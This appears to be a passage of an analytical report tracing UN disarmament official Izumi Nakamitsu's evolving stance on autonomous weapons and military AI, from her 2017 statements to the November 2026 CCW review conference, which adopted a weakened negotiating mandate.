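The last measure would have ruled out an ordinary gas station. But the commander could follow the whole list and the tractor driver could still die, because none of these steps lets a person look at the tractor. The limits reduce how many mistakes the drone can make, but they don't give anyone control over a particular mistake.

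The draft said only that states "should" take these steps, and the report the group adopted in September 2026 was weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, but it still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on software changing its own mission parameters.

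#### Whether a treaty would add anything

According to Al-Monitor (2026), Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. This argument is awkward for Nakamitsu because using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful, so the first tier appears to forbid nothing new. Much of the December draft restates old rules, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Russia wants each state to decide what form human control should take.

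Nakamitsu replies that existing law has "gray zones", but she does not list them. The drone example suggests a few. It is unclear whether checking a sensor profile before launch satisfies the duty to verify a target, how long the check remains good if it does, and whether a commander may rely on software that is right nine times out of ten. The law requires feasible precautions but sets no accuracy rate or time limit. Austria told the September meeting that without legal clarity states would adopt "a myriad of national approaches". Austria's version of the argument is better than Nakamitsu's because it places the value of a treaty in the second tier, where governments would have to agree on common answers.

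It still doesn't follow that the answers must be in a treaty. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI rejects the idea that the only alternative to a full ban is nothing. Policymakers are also weighing political commitments, continued dialogue and rules introduced piece by piece. Nakamitsu's grey zones are a reason for agreed rules, but she needs a further argument for making those rules binding. She has answered this objection in outline, but not the claims that machines may err less and that commanders already bear responsibility.

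### Responsibility from design to use

For military AI in general, Nakamitsu asks for responsible behaviour rather than a treaty, and she wants it to cover design, data collection, development, deployment and use. The idea is that a commander may be unable to correct in battle a fault that engineers introduced years earlier. If a drone's training images contained no tractors, for example, the mistake began with the data, and the commander might have had no sign of it by the time of the launch.

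She gave *Envoy* two examples. Developers should not design AI systems that people could use for malicious purposes, and armies should not test AI-enabled weapons on the battlefield without first making sure that they can use them responsibly and lawfully. The first is too broad to guide anyone. She says that people can turn civilian technology into weapons, so the rule would exclude nearly every capable system. The second is much more useful because it would have applied directly to the July drone, whose software Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes as "experimental".

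The December draft lists steps for putting the idea into practice. States should review a weapon's legality during development and again after any change that significantly affects how it selects targets. They should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce data bias and automation bias. In October 2025 Nakamitsu also recommended the REAIM commission's idea of "responsibility by design", which means building ethics and legal compliance into a system from the start. She said diplomats should pay it more attention.

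Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Türkiye stated for the record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, which an inspector would need to find the missing tractors. India warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research.

*Envoy*'s interviewer raised a more basic problem. Responsibility was supposed to govern nuclear weapons too, yet the same threat remained 65 years later, so the interviewer asked whether responsibility was enough. "It's a first step," Nakamitsu answered. She agreed that technology often develops faster than diplomats can negotiate, then turned to AI in nuclear command. Her answer is candid but incomplete, because the interviewer was asking what happens when governments accept a responsibility and then neglect it. For autonomous weapons, her next step is a treaty. For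 other military AI, the closest equivalent is the permanent dialogue among states that Guterres and the commission both recommended and that she welcomed in 2025. That dialogue might eventually produce rules, but it gives governments no new reason to keep their promises now.

### Companies and engineers

Private companies build much of this technology, and Nakamitsu mostly treats them as partners. When Columbia's journal raised the Google employees' protests in 2018, she did not say whether the protesters were right. She praised the "excellent private sector engagement" in the Geneva talks, including Google's, and spoke of "responsible innovation". She took as her model the voluntary codes that scientists and institutions had adopted in biology and chemistry, such as the Hague Ethical Guidelines, developed within the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The comparison is weak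 in one respect, because those codes supported existing treaty bans on chemical and biological weapons, and autonomous weapons have no such ban.

Nakamitsu spoke approvingly to *Envoy* about a visit to Silicon Valley "a few years back", where engineers said their profession needed strong ethical standards to prevent the misuse of their algorithms. Laura Nolan of Stop Killer Robots is less trusting. "We do not generally trust industries to self-regulate," she says in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, and she sees no reason to make an exception for defence or technology firms.

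Companies sometimes resist. According to OODA Loop's *‘Killer Robots’ Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says*, the issue Guterres raised in July 2026 had been central to the AI company Anthropic's split with the Pentagon earlier that year. But one company's refusal does not bind its competitors, and a chip maker may not know that its product will end up in a drone.

The episode notes for the Carnegie India podcast by Bhandari and Nakamitsu contain a commercial argument for companies to accept rules, though it may not be Nakamitsu's own. According to the notes, evidence-based rules would let users adopt AI systems faster, while without rules, bad outcomes could hold the industry back. The argument is plausible, since an army's lawyers can approve a product sooner if they know which tests it must pass. But it is an odd argument for disarmament, because faster adoption means more military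 AI. The notes also include no evidence that regulation has sped up adoption.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz would go further and make companies liable for the harm their weapons cause. He criticises the September report for assigning them no responsibility. In her interviews and talks, Nakamitsu has asked companies for ethical standards and advice, but she has not called for them to be legally liable.

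## How her position on international rules changed, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026 Nakamitsu went from raising questions about autonomous weapons to urging governments to start treaty negotiations. Guterres was already calling for a ban in 2018, so the change is smaller than it looks. After that, the main change was that she presented his demand more firmly.

### From a list of options to a deadline

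On 22 May 2017, three weeks into the job, Nakamitsu wrote to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on Guterres's behalf. On 7 June she gave a six-page speech at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, her first detailed statement on the subject. According to the campaign, she set out the UN's "fundamental concerns" and said that fully autonomous weapons raise serious questions about international security and global norms.

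Her 2018 essay for AI for Good described a "spectrum" of possible answers. It started with "soft law", such as industry codes of conduct, then moved to more formal transparency and confidence measures, through which states reassure one another about what they are doing, and finally to legally binding instruments "if necessary". She wanted governments to examine every option, after "serious conversations" about how people were already using the technology. The phrase "if necessary" makes a treaty sound like a last resort, but it may not have expressed any particular doubt about a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the essay also covered military intelligence and command systems.

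By December 2018 Guterres had called for a ban. When Columbia's journal asked about his stance, Nakamitsu mentioned it alongside "other views" and put more emphasis on a narrower point, "an emerging consensus" that humans should keep control over the use of force. She said Guterres would support states' efforts to "elaborate new measures" for that purpose, but that "political will" was missing.

The CCW's 2021 review conference ended without progress after eight years of work, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked moves towards binding rules. In 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by the end of 2026, as delegates recalled at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The AP's November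 2026 report, published by ABC News, instead describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target that states also missed.

In May 2024, NHK reported Nakamitsu's alarm about AI weapons. That same month, the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). She was therefore warning a Japanese audience about weapons when its own government did not want a treaty on them. The English retelling of NHK's report is too loosely worded to show how strongly she called for a treaty.

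She was clearer in an interview with Envoy Magazine that autumn. She said "we hope" to move from discussion to negotiation, but on whether states would meet Guterres's deadline she said "Probably not", because of "the way mandates are structured". In 2023 CCW members had asked their expert group only for "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and the group was due to report to the review conference in November 2026. Unless states changed the mandate early, negotiations could not begin until about six weeks before the deadline for finishing them, so her doubt was reasonable. In March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, agreed that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

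Her other forecast was too optimistic. She hoped that states would agree a negotiating mandate before 2026, and they did not.

### From autonomous weapons to all military AI

By 2024 Nakamitsu was spending much more time on military AI in general. The 2018 essay had already mentioned AI in command systems and "possibly even in nuclear arsenals", but the formal talks she could point to then were on autonomous weapons. Six years later governments had opened several other forums, which she described to *Envoy* in some detail.

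The REAIM summits were the main discussions outside the UN. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, participating states adopted a "Blueprint for Action". Nakamitsu stressed that China was "deeply and actively engaged" and welcomed the strong presence of private companies. She also mentioned a political declaration led by the United States, which 56 countries had endorsed. Although the declaration was outside the UN, UN officials received regular updates on it, and she found such discussions "quite helpful in creating a global level conversation".

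The next step was to bring the subject into the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea were sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which Nakamitsu expected to pass. It would ask the Secretary-General for a report on the challenges and opportunities, with states' views annexed, and governments would then discuss what to do. By October 2025 she was citing that report. Austria had meanwhile proposed separate consultations on autonomous weapons to cover matters that the Geneva talks neglected, such as the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

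Nakamitsu compared these efforts with the talks on cybersecurity, which she said had also started outside the UN before states took them up inside it. She expected the cybersecurity talks to gain a permanent UN platform in 2025. The comparison explains why she did not treat REAIM or the American declaration as rivals. But it is less encouraging for rules, because a permanent platform gives governments somewhere to talk without obliging them to agree on anything.

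In her REAIM remarks of October 2025, Nakamitsu said AI had been "relatively new to many States" when the summit process created its expert commission in 2023. Two years later, 98 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate addressed disarmament and international security, and many of them raised AI. The Security Council had also held an open debate on AI the month before her remarks. Interest had clearly grown, but it is unclear by how much, because the 98 include speakers who addressed disarmament or security without raising AI, and she gave no equivalent figure for 2023.

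She still did not ask for a general treaty on military AI. She came closest on nuclear weapons, where she "took particular note" of the commission's call for a binding instrument to keep launch decisions under human control. Diplomats use that phrase to show interest without endorsing a proposal.

### Her appeals before the 2026 conference

Nakamitsu had become more direct about autonomous weapons by June 2025, when she told UN News that a legal ban was "the United Nations position". Unlike in 2018, she did not mention "other views". In 2026, as the deadline approached, she set out her requests to diplomats in two video messages.

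She sent a message to the expert group, which began its last session on 31 August. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), she warned that "the window for effective international action is narrowing" and asked for consensus on the elements of an instrument. She did not ask the group to back a treaty, a question its mandate left open. In September she addressed the committee preparing the review conference, which would have the power to open negotiations. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), she said that Guterres and the Red Cross president saw the conference as "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding instrument. This time she added her own appeal to Guterres's demand, saying, "I urge you to seize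 this opportunity."

On 21 September she gave an interview to Newsweek's Japanese edition (ニューズウィーク日本版), which published it on 13 October as *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?"). The magazine's introduction moves from generative AI to agents that plan and act by themselves, then to artificial general intelligence and a possible "superintelligence" beyond human ability. This progression is the magazine's framing, not her forecast. According to the introduction, she feels a strong sense of crisis that such advances are coming just as rivalry between great powers makes security worse.

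The rivalry that concerns her also affects rules, because governments that distrust each other have more reason to fear each other's weapons but also more reason to keep their own. In 2018, when Columbia's journal asked how states could agree while arms control was under attack, she answered that the difficulties gave "further impetus" to the work, but events over the next two months did little to support that answer.

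### What states agreed in Geneva

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with wide support for a treaty. On 29 October a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiating an instrument on LAWS. 日本時事新聞 lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus; China abstained. Fewer states, though still many, supported binding rules specifically. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

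There were three competing proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, and said that states should settle the remaining disputes by negotiating instead of repeating old discussions. A third proposal allowed two years. The table compares them with the final decision, as 日本時事新聞 reports it.

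| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 members' meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 members' meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 members' meeting | 10 a year |

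The two-year proposal had a clear majority early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He describes how the text then changed:

1. By Thursday evening the proposal's main phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
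3. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold says Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that disappeared in the last step. His account needs some caution because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and negotiators met behind closed doors. Other evidence broadly supports it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate". According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), Russian objections to the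 rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The final document doesn't name any objectors, but it records that states failed to adopt even an agenda.

The group will meet again from 1 March 2027. It must write the instrument and recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group decides by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation in 2028.

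### A glass half full or half empty

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to the AP report published by ABC News, but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Reuters attributes "significant achievement" to Thoeni. Both may well have said it, since UN officials and conference presidents tend to describe hard-won agreements in similar terms.

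There is a reasonable case for reading the result optimistically. The group's task has moved from collecting elements for an instrument to writing it. The conference also formally endorsed the elements agreed in September, including a working description of LAWS. Five years earlier, the same kind of conference had produced nothing. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

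But the conference failed by the standard she set in 2024. She told *Envoy* then that the "critical step" was to turn a mandate for discussion into one for negotiation, and states refused negotiation. The draft also lost its reference to prohibitions and restrictions, which are the substance of the treaty Guterres wants. That loss matters even if diplomats who draft a text together are negotiating, whatever they call it. "Significant achievement" therefore seems too generous, although Nakamitsu's office has promised to support the process and she could hardly have announced its failure.

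Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" in The New Indian Express, where Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" and said the technology was "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International told the AP that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but took the large majority in favour of negotiations as a "strong signal".

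The bigger disagreement is about where to negotiate next. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold agrees. Nakamitsu had called the CCW "a uniquely important instrument" two months earlier. The CCW has succeeded before, with a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them and that 111 states have joined. The October vote suggests that talks in the General Assembly could win majority support, but 日本時事新聞 points out that if the major powers stayed out of a treaty, Japan could be bound by rules that did not cover its neighbours' weapons. Campaigners have the stronger case on speed. Nakamitsu's preference for the CCW makes sense only if the major military powers might eventually accept binding rules there, and the November talks gave little sign of that.

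### Why her message became firmer

Guterres's position explains most of the change. Nakamitsu was still listing options in early 2018, reported his call for a ban after he made it, and repeated his 2026 deadline after he set it. The wording also stayed much the same. In December 2018 she said he wanted to ban machines with "the power and discretion to take human life", and UN News quoted him using almost the same words in May 2025. He leaves office at the end of 2026. If his successor takes a softer position and she then does too, that will further support this explanation.

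Guterres wanted a ban at both dates, so his position does not explain why the "other views" disappeared. The reason is probably growing support among governments. In 2018 Nakamitsu could name only "several States" that shared his position, but by November 2026 about 100 countries backed binding rules. It is easier to call a ban the UN's position when half the membership wants one, even if some of its most powerful members still object.

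The wars in Ukraine and Gaza seem to have changed how urgently she spoke more than what she proposed. She opened the *Envoy* interview with both wars, and in August 2026 she wanted "guardrails before these systems become more widespread". But Guterres had proposed the treaty in July 2023, before the war in Gaza, and she described the same two-tier plan afterwards.

Her audiences also differed. Within weeks in 2026, she asked one group of diplomats for elements and another for a decision to negotiate, and each request matched what that group had the power to do. Her 2018 essay was for readers interested in technology in general, so a broad range of possible rules suited it. Comparing that essay with a speech to treaty negotiators exaggerates how much her position changed.

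There is little direct evidence that her personal view changed. She was "hopeful" about human control in 2018. In 2024 she still only hoped for negotiations, and she thought Guterres's deadline was unrealistic. Her support for a treaty may have grown over these years, but she stayed cautious when speaking for herself about its chances.
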